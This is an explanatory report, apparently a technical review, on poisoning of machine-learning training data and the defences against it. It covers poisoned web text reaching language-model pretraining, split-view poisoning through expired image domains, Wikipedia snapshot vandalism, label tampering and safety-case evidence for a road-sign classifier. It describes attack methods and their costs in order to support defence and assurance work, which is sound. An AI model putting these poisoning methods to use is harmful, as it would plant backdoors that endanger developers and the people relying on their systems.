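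Some pipelines also delete repeated passages. *Olmo 3* describes a method that finds repeated strings of text, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports removing identical and similar lines. Either method could delete a comment copied word for word, though Graf and colleagues did not test this.

Varied wording defeats all these methods, and attackers can now produce it easily. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles. The 250-document study combined different opening texts with different random gibberish, so its poisoned documents had little in common except the trigger. Deduplication might even raise the share of poisoned documents. If it removes half of the clean documents and none of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share roughly doubles, although the number of poisoned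 documents stays the same.

The effect of deduplication also depends on how widely a developer searches for copies. *Tucano 2 Cool* deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately. With that approach, a poisoned page that stays online through five crawls could enter the training set five times.

### Manipulated text in real training data

There are few documented cases of manipulated text in real pretraining data. The best evidence comes from tools that opponents of AI have put online. One of them, Poison Fountain, supplies website owners with faulty text and code to serve to AI companies' crawlers. When it launched in January 2026, the aim stated on its website was to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Other tools, known as tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages,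 mainly to waste the crawlers' time.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched public data for the output of such tools. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, from three web addresses disclosed on Reddit. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes had also got into FineWeb, a filtered public dataset that developers use for pretraining. The researchers searched for addresses they already knew, so the discovery did not depend on any filter.

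They also collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About 68% of the sample contained an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. The team then ran the output through copies of four public filtering pipelines.

| Pipeline | Type of data | Poison Fountain output that passed |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | Code | 93.6% |
| C4 | Text | 50.8% |
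| FineWeb | Text | 13.0% |
| DCLM | Text | 0.1% |

Ordinary code from GitHub passed the StarCoder2 filters 95.0% of the time, so those filters hardly distinguished faulty code from normal code. Results for the text pipelines differed widely, so much depends on which filter a developer chooses. Even a strict filter may be reacting to style, since a trivial change in punctuation raised the survival of tarpit pages from 16.4% to 91.9% without making them more sensible. Exact deduplication would have removed few of the Poison Fountain responses, because 98% were unique.

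These figures do not show that any model was harmed. The StarCoder2 test measured what would happen if someone uploaded the code to public repositories, and a document in Common Crawl may not have reached a training set. A single tarpit page in FineWeb is very unlikely to have a noticeable effect.

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a filter for propaganda from Russian state-controlled media, which published research had shown to be spreading falsehoods across the web and into language models. The filter removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The developers started from knowledge of the publishers, much as the researchers had started from the tools' addresses. Some of the propaganda may have been meant only for human readers, but the developers did not need to establish that before removing it.

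Without such leads, a developer would have to judge whether each document is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors that human reviewers had found in the Poison Fountain sample. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

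## Origin, traceability and integrity checks

The developers who filtered out Russian propaganda started with knowledge of who had published it. Some ordinary data-quality requirements, such as EASA's on traceability and protection against corruption, also cover where a sample came from, who has changed it, and whether the file is still the same. These checks have an advantage over outlier filters because making a poisoned photograph look normal does not hide a changed file or an unknown supplier.

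### Links whose content can change

Many web-scale image datasets are lists of links and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves. Whoever controls a listed address on the day of the download decides which image the developer receives. An attacker who controls the address can replace the original image, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning because the publisher and the developer see different images at the same address. The replacement doesn't have to pass the publisher's quality checks, which may have taken place years earlier.

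The table shows how many images in five datasets were on expired domains, and how many an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on such domains.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
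| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

For $60, an attacker could buy control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M for a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired links, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it came out, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

The team bought six expired domains from each of these datasets and counted the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. In six months it recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time, even though the captions were unchanged.

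Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. One domain in CC3M had a new owner and was returning different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements.

### What a hash check stops

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist tampering. With a function such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel of an image gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Carlini and colleagues propose that the publisher list the hash of every image. The developer then hashes each downloaded image and discards it if the result differs from the listed hash. This stops split-view poisoning completely, as long as the publisher calculated the hashes before the attack and the list can be trusted.

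An integrity check also rejects harmless changes. CC3M had 3.3 million images in 2018, and 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites had changed the other 1.8 million, for example by resizing, cropping or re-encoding them. A developer who enforced the check would keep a third of the original dataset. Sites that re-encode their images probably differ from sites that don't, so the check could also make the data less representative.

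Perceptual hashes would tolerate such changes, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

A hash cannot reveal poison that was in the file when the hash was computed. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which many developers use for training. Someone who predicts when the snapshot will reach an article can vandalise the article just beforehand. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and the vandalised text would pass a hash check. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts. They suggest taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of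 bad edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%.

The carmaker has an easier task than a web-scale developer because it can store all 50,000 photographs and hash them on delivery. Any photographs that the supplier had already poisoned would still pass a later hash check.

### What publishers have done since

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests it had observed. Both steps were necessary. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

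Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. LAION reissued its largest index as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion link-caption pairs, because of illegal content, not poisoning. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the index contains a hash of each image file. Developers should confirm this before relying on it, because Carlini and colleagues found that the hashes released with the earlier LAION-5B covered only the text of the address and caption.

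### Signed datasets

An intruder who can replace a photograph can often also replace a hash stored beside it. To prevent this, the publisher digitally signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how such methods, developed for software, can authenticate datasets and models.

Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, designed a version that also protects labels. For each sound recording in a training set, the system calculates

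leaf = SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the recording, hash of its features).

It then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats the process with the results until a single code is left, called the Merkle root. Changing one label changes the root. The training software checks the signed root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. Verifying one of the carmaker's 50,000 photographs would require only about 16 other hashes instead of the whole dataset.

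Signing stops an outsider from altering the dataset or passing off another one as the publisher's, but it doesn't stop a dishonest publisher or someone who has stolen the key. Dahme lists a compromised annotation company as a possible attacker and recommends signatures as a defence, but signatures help only against changes made after signing. If the company delivers false labels and the developer signs them, the root will match at every later check.

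### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each sample came from and who has changed it. The record makes other checks possible, such as the count by source that could reveal one photographer's 50 extra stop signs, and it limits the damage once somebody discovers an attack, but it doesn't block any poison by itself.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to document where public training data came from. It explains that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The record should include at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website was serving poisoned images during a certain week, the developer can check whether any of them are in its dataset.

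To create Re-LAION-5B, LAION compared its index with lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. Anyone with a dataset derived from the old index can compare it with the new index and delete the same entries. But the search depended on partners who already knew which images to look for.

A record can also be false. If the supplier writes that a trusted photographer took the 50 poisoned pictures, the carmaker's count by source will point to the wrong person or to nobody. Comparing the supplier's record with camera files and payment records might reveal the false entry.

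### Access to the labels

Access control limits who can enter or change labels, and a log records who made each change. Access control stops employees with no role in labelling from altering labels, and it limits what an intruder can do with one annotator's account. It does not stop annotators from entering false labels for photographs the carmaker has assigned to them.

How the carmaker assigns photographs therefore matters. Dahme's experiment shows that an attacker may need to change only a few labels if they are all in one rare class. Only 2.7% of the dataset's roughly 9,600 traffic recordings were of trucks. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", about a quarter of the trucks used for training, made the model classify 95.7% of new truck recordings as cars. An annotator who could choose which recordings to label could pick out the trucks, but one who received a random 1% of the dataset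 would see only two or three trucks.

Limiting what annotators can see may help too, since the label-only attack by Jha, Hayase and Oh worked much less well when the attacker knew less of the training set.

### Labelling everything twice

In independent double labelling, two people label each photograph without seeing each other's answers, and a third resolves disagreements. Developers use it mainly to find honest mistakes, but it may be the best ordinary control against poisoning that changes only the labels. Software often missed the dogs that an attacker had relabelled as cats because it learned from the false labels, whereas a person who has never seen the false label will usually label the dog correctly.

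Suppose the supplier has 100 annotators and an attacker has bribed five of them. If one person labels each photograph, the five control about 2,500 of the 50,000 labels, including 20 of the 400 stop signs. If the carmaker assigns two people at random, both are bribed with probability

(5/100) × (4/99) ≈ 0.2%,

so they control about 101 labels, and on average fewer than one stop sign. The disagreements would also show that the same five people were often in the minority.

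The calculation holds only if the two labels are independent. If both annotators see a label suggested by the same model, they may both accept its mistake. If the supplier runs the whole process, it can change the labels after both annotators have finished. The carmaker would do better to have its own staff or a second company provide the second label, although this roughly doubles the cost of labelling.

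Labelling every photograph twice would also expose most dirty-label poison, including the 50 stickered stop signs that a review of 1,000 photographs could easily miss. Like any label review, it would not expose clean-label poison.

### Government guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They recommend a signed, append-only database that records every change to the data. The original version should carry a signature, and each revision should be signed by the person who made it. Developers should verify the database before every training run, and stop and audit it if the check fails.

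The agencies adopt Carlini and colleagues' remedy for split-view poisoning, in which publishers attach hashes and developers discard any data that do not match. They admit that this cannot work for raw web crawls, which have no original version to compare with. For these, they suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use them for now.

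Some of the agencies' other advice is weaker. They list data quality control as a defence against poisoning and say it should detect poisoned samples through integrity checks, statistical deviation or pattern recognition, but they give no detection rates. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but the experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size give little support for that. Watching for abrupt changes in a model's performance, which they treat as a sign of an attack, would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

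The closest thing to a successor is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide to AI supply chains that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised in March with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. It refers readers to the 2025 document for conventional data security, so it supplements that document. It is clearer about the limits of hashes and signatures, which it says do not cover changes made before publication. It advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and says prevention is often more effective than detection.

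ETSI's standard is stricter in form because many of its provisions are mandatory, but it requires developers to release hashes only for the model components they share, not for training data.

### How widely developers use these controls

There is no good measurement of how many developers hash, sign or double-label their training data, but there is some evidence on traceability. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and found training datasets listed in the metadata of only 7.1%. Some other developers may describe their data elsewhere or keep private records, but a company that downloads a model from the site usually can't trace its training data from the metadata.

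TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey in which 44% of organisations could not trace where sensitive data went after it entered an AI workflow. This finding concerns leaks of a company's own data more than the origin of training data, so it provides little evidence about poisoning.

### Independent data

The NSA and its partners also want training and test sets that don't overlap, but they list this under statistical bias, not poisoning. Separation alone does little against an attacker because, as the earlier examples showed, a random split puts poisoned photographs in both sets, and a test set from another supplier would rarely contain the trigger.

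The separation between training and test images is also harder to check than it seems. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), one dataset of images made from app files had no repeated file hashes, yet 14.2% of the test images in a simple split were pixel-for-pixel identical to training images. Files with different contents can produce the same image. The carmaker could have the same problem if the supplier saved a photograph twice in different formats, so it should compare the images as well as the files.

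An independent test set can still reveal poison that damages a whole class. In Dahme's experiment, the test recordings of trucks had correct labels, so the failure was visible in the results for that class, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Errors on a class that makes up a share β of the test data can lower overall accuracy by at most β. For the carmaker's stop signs, β is 0.8%, so a model that misread every one of them could still have high overall accuracy. The carmaker therefore needs to know the model's accuracy on each class, measured against labels that the attacker could not change.

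The measurements suggest that per-class results would reveal a version of the attack that adds a trigger to the recordings, because the model misclassified 94.9% of trucks whether or not they carried the trigger. Dahme's summary of defences states that per-class results would miss this version. That would be true of a successful backdoor, which does not affect how the model classifies trucks without the trigger.

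Independent suppliers can offer more protection than independent training and test sets. Both government guides suggest training several models and comparing them. The carmaker could train three, each on photographs from a different supplier. If one supplier has planted the sticker, only that supplier's model should classify a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and the other two would outvote it. This would work even against clean-label poison that no check had found. However, the carmaker would have to pay for three datasets and run three models in the car, and the vote would fail if two suppliers had copied the same poisoned photographs from the web.

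## Data-quality conformity as evidence in a safety case

A carmaker that has checked its labels, coverage and checksums must present the results to whoever decides whether the car may go on the road. It presents them in a safety case, which contains assurance arguments for the parts of the system. Whether a clean data-quality report counts as evidence against poisoning depends on the claim the carmaker uses it to support.

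### From claim to evidence

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. They provide templates for these arguments in the form of diagrams. Each diagram has a main claim at the top. Below it, a strategy explains how smaller claims together support the main one, and each smaller claim leads to evidence, such as a test report. Other boxes record context, assumptions and justifications.

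The AMLAS template for data has four main parts:

- The top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
- One supporting claim is that the data requirements make it possible to build a model that meets its safety requirements. The evidence is a written justification.
- Another supporting claim is that the data meet those requirements. The developer argues this separately for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, with validation results as evidence.
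- A justification explains why the developer chose these types of requirement.

Developers could address poisoning in that justification, because they would have to explain why deliberate changes to the data did not need a separate requirement. Hawkins and colleagues also advise developers to treat a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. A requirement to prevent a sticker from making the model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign would clearly qualify. AMLAS is therefore compatible with an argument about poisoning, although its data stage never mentions it.

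For accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues suggest examining the labelling process, having experts check random samples, and using several sources of data to avoid systematic errors. They cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. Such improvements make honest labels better, but only the use of several sources limits what a dishonest supplier can do, since each supplier then controls a smaller share of the data.

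In ISO/PAS 8800, clause 8 covers assurance arguments, including their context, the categories of evidence and how to evaluate the result. Clause 11 supplies the dataset evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists a further requirement that developers verify the AI system to gain "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". This could matter for poisoning because a backdoor is functionality the developer did not intend.

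### What published examples include

Hawkins's use case, written for BSI, the British standards body, closely resembles the carmaker's problem. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, sorted into 43 classes, but the finished system has to recognise signs on British roads. Five requirements cover the camera, the types of sign, the labelled boxes around signs, the balance between classes and the range of conditions. To meet them, the developers removed signs that do not exist in Britain, trained the labellers and checked a random sample of their work. They also generated artificial rain because the dataset had too few images of heavy rain.

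To save time, the developers started with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck and then trained it on the 52,000 images. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes. If the truck network already had a backdoor, no check of those images could reveal it.

Abbaspour and colleagues looked for documented evidence of the ISO/PAS 8800 dataset properties in nine datasets, simulators, studies and tools. They counted a property as addressed if they found at least one explicit mechanism for it. All four real-world driving datasets had explicit evidence of integrity but only partial evidence of accuracy, mainly because their publishers had not reported measured label errors. They define integrity as controls against corruption or processing errors, so evidence of integrity does not rule out poisoned images from a supplier. They leave protection against attacks and unauthorised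 changes to future research.

*Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, uses an unusually broad definition of completeness. An image set is incomplete if, for example, the background is inappropriately correlated with the type of animal. By that definition, a dataset in which yellow squares always accompany the label "speed limit" would also be incomplete, but a developer would still have to think of looking for yellow squares.

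The foreword to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) lists poisoning, along with bias and omission, as a problem of training data. The foreword to the previous year's edition (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025) had no such sentence. Anyone who claims conformance must identify and analyse unintended behaviour that results from malicious data. The club defines integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered", and a matching checksum would support only the claim that the data is unaltered.

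| Source | Mentions poisoning? | Evidence suggested for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues (AMLAS) | Not in the data stage | None in the data stage |
| Ashmore and colleagues | No | None |
| Hawkins (BSI use case) | No | None |
| Abbaspour and colleagues | Not by name, but lists attacks on datasets as future research | None |
| Safety-Critical Systems Club (main requirements) | Yes | A report on unintended behaviour, with no specific test |

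The omissions are partly due to scope. Hawkins states at the outset that the use case addresses errors caused by functional insufficiencies. A carmaker that copies the example without that limitation could easily make a broader claim than its evidence supports.

### An argument for the road-sign classifier

Suppose the carmaker's top claim is "The training data are free of safety-relevant defects." It supports the claim with evidence like that in the BSI use case, plus checksums and a certificate from the supplier. The NSA and its partners advise asking suppliers for certification, according to Cyber Exchange's summary of their guidance, *National Cyber Security Centre*.

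Suppose the supplier poisoned 50 of the 50,000 photographs before delivery. The poisoned photographs show either stop signs with stickers on them, labelled "speed limit", or correctly labelled speed-limit signs with a faint pattern. The table compares each piece of evidence with what the carmaker would see if the data were clean.

| Evidence | Stickered signs, wrong labels | Faint pattern, correct labels |
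|---|---|---|
| Supplier's camera resembles the car's | No difference | No difference |
| Signs from other countries removed | No difference | No difference |
| Labellers completed their training | No difference | No difference |
| Experts reviewed 1,000 labels | One more error on average | No difference |
| Classes are balanced | At most 50 more photographs in a large class | Little or no difference |
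| Every listed condition has enough photographs | Little or no difference | Little or no difference |
| Checksums match those from delivery | No difference | No difference |
| Supplier certified the data | No difference if the supplier lies | No difference if the supplier lies |
| Model is accurate on a random fifth of the data | Little or no difference | Little or no difference |
| Model is accurate on separately collected photographs | Little or no difference unless some show the sticker | Little or no difference unless some show the pattern |

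Only the label review has a reasonable chance of revealing poisoning, and only if the labels are wrong. Good results from the other checks are still evidence against defects such as an unsuitable camera or a lack of snow scenes, because each defect would change the corresponding result.

The BSI use case also shows how a backdoored model could meet a performance requirement. The model must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. If one stop sign in a thousand has the attacker's sticker, the model can miss that sign in every frame and its detection rate will fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

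An error rate averaged over frames also doesn't show whether the errors occur together. Hawkins explains that the car has several chances to recognise each sign as it approaches. If the model missed 5% of frames independently, it would miss ten in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. But a sticker on the sign is visible in all ten frames and could cause the same mistake in each.

The carmaker can repair its argument by splitting the top claim in two. The first claim would be that accidental defects are within the agreed limits, which most of the evidence in the table supports. The second would be that nobody has altered the data in a way that makes the car unsafe. The argument for the second claim should start with a threat assessment, since little of the evidence already listed, apart from the label review, supports that claim.

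### What a random audit can find

The value of that review depends on its size. Suppose the dataset has grown to a million photographs, 50 of them poisoned, and auditors inspect 5,000 at random. Each poisoned photograph has a 0.5% chance of being in the audit, so the chance that the auditors see at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

They must also recognise it. If they recognise each poisoned photograph they see with probability r, the chance of finding at least one falls to

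1 − (1 − 0.005r)⁵⁰.

| Share of poisoned photographs recognised | Chance that an audit of 5,000 finds one | Audit size needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | about 58,000 |
| 50% | 12% | about 116,000 |
| 14% | 3.4% | about 415,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No audit is large enough |

The 14% row corresponds to the test in which professional annotators missed 86% of correctly labelled poison. The formula assumes that recognising one photograph doesn't change the auditors' chance of recognising another. If all 50 have the same invisible pattern, the auditors will probably miss every one, however many they inspect.

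The same audit works very well for checking ordinary label quality. If the auditors find no errors in 5,000 photographs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of the labels are wrong, assuming that they recognise every error. But in a dataset of a million photographs, that still allows up to 600 wrong labels, 12 times the number of poisoned photographs in the example.

A clean audit should therefore change the carmaker's opinion about poisoning only slightly. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has planted 50 poisoned photographs. If the auditors recognise all the poison they see, finding none lowers the probability to

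(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

If they recognise only 14%, the probability falls to 9.7%.

Choosing which photographs to inspect can help much more than inspecting a few thousand extra. If all the poison is in one class of 100,000 photographs, and the auditors correctly guess which class and take their entire sample from it, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned photograph. If they divide the sample equally among ten classes of that size, the chance is 22% again.

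### Does conformity mislead?

A data-quality report arguably does harm in a safety case. A regulator who reads that the data are accurate, complete and intact may conclude that nobody has tampered with them, although most of the evidence would look the same if somebody had. The carmaker may also feel less need to pay for security work.

A defender of the standards would reply that nobody claimed they protect against attackers. An AMLAS argument records its assumptions, and the scope of the BSI use case is clear. That is a good answer if the carmaker writes down that attacks are excluded and the regulator notices. Finding out how often assessors draw the wrong conclusion would take an experiment with real safety cases.

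Quality checks are useful as a first barrier. Thorough label review can expose wrong labels and force an attacker to use correctly labelled poison, which was weaker in the experiments by Barni, Kallas and Tondi. Traceability records also help investigators after an attack. These benefits do not justify assuming that several checks together make a strong defence.

Suppose a label review misses half of the wrong labels and an automatic neighbour check misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, 20% of the wrong labels get past both. But correctly labelled poison may get past both almost every time. The carmaker should therefore claim credit for a check only against the kinds of poison for which it has measured that check's performance.

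A third position is that quality evidence is harmless if the developer argues security separately, as EASA and the European standards bodies intend. Under AMLAS, the developer of a machine-learning component already does something similar by explicitly assuming that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaving the proof to the safety case for the whole system. The carmaker could likewise state the assumption that nobody has deliberately altered the training data and refer to a security argument that supports it.

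That security argument would need different evidence. *Development-time threats*, by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends a documented chain of custody, training pipelines that others can reproduce, and adversarial testing before release to address malicious training of AI agents. All three are also relevant to road signs. A reproducible pipeline can show that the carmaker trained the model on the dataset it claims to have used, but not that the dataset was clean.

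Separate arguments can still become inconsistent. If the data team buys another 5,000 photographs after the security team has finished, the assumption may no longer hold. The Safety-Critical Systems Club requires developers to maintain assurance through every change and reuse, and to match their confidence in the evidence to the data's contribution to risk. For stop signs, developers would have to reopen the security argument whenever the training data change.

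Arguing security separately is the most defensible of these positions if the carmaker states the assumption and does the security work. If it omits either, the objection about false reassurance is correct.

### Planting known poison

One way to meet EASA's objective IS-03 is for the carmaker to plant poison itself. A trial of the dataset checks could proceed as follows:

1. The security team chooses kinds of poison that fit its threat assessment. Someone outside the review team adds 50 poisoned photographs to a copy of the dataset.
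2. The reviewers run their normal checks without knowing which photographs are poisoned or how many there are.
3. The security team counts the poisoned and good photographs that the reviewers flag.
4. The developers train a test model on the remaining photographs and measure the attack success rate.
5. They delete the copy and the test model, then use hashes to confirm that the original dataset has not changed.

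AMLAS calls for a similar separation when developers verify a model. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep the data from the developers. In the BSI use case, they concentrated on fog, poor light and partly hidden signs. An equally independent team could also test for planted triggers.

The result of such a trial bears directly on the claim about deliberate changes, unlike most of the evidence in the table above. If the reviewers find 45 of the 50 planted photographs, the measured recall is 90%. If they find no other poison, the original data are very unlikely to contain 50 more photographs of the same kind, because the reviewers would probably have found most of them.

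If the reviewers find other poison, the carmaker can estimate how much remains. Software engineers use this method, called error seeding, to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs. Suppose the reviewers find nine poisoned photographs besides those planted for the test. At 90% recall, the original data probably contained about ten, so about one is left. The estimate is useful only if the real poison is as easy to find as the planted poison.

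A recall figure needs a margin of error. Finding 45 of 50 planted photographs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, the reviewers would have to find all of about 300 planted photographs.

Even those 300 would be weak evidence about other attacks if they all had the same yellow sticker. A reviewer who notices the sticker once will probably recognise it every time, so the trial is closer to a single test than to 300 independent ones. Testing different attacks is more informative. If the checks catch all ten of ten different attacks, the carmaker can be 95% confident of catching at least 74% of attacks, but only if future attacks resemble a random selection from the same group.

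A real attacker does not choose poison at random and may look for a kind that the trial left out. The carmaker should therefore also let the security team design poison with full knowledge of the checks. Any poison that gets past the checks would reveal a weakness, but if none does, that would show only that this team failed.

High recall does not guarantee a safe model, so the carmaker also needs the attack success rate from the fourth step of the trial. It should also report how many good photographs the checks flagged, because reviewers can reach perfect recall by rejecting every photograph.

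### Evidence that does not depend on finding the poison

The carmaker can also test whether the car stays safe when the classifier is wrong. Hawkins mentions that a system could use the car's GPS position to estimate the probability that a stop sign is ahead. If the classifier reports a speed-limit sign where the map shows a stop sign, the car could slow and prepare to stop. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a backup without machine learning may reduce how much assurance the learned component needs.

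To test the backup, engineers could replace the classifier's output with "speed limit" at known stop signs on a test track and count how often the car still stops. They would not need to know the trigger or find any poisoned photographs. The result would apply to any attack, known or unknown, that causes this mistake, as long as the attacker cannot also change the map. The backup would not help at a temporary stop sign that is not on the map, so the carmaker would have to report those results separately.
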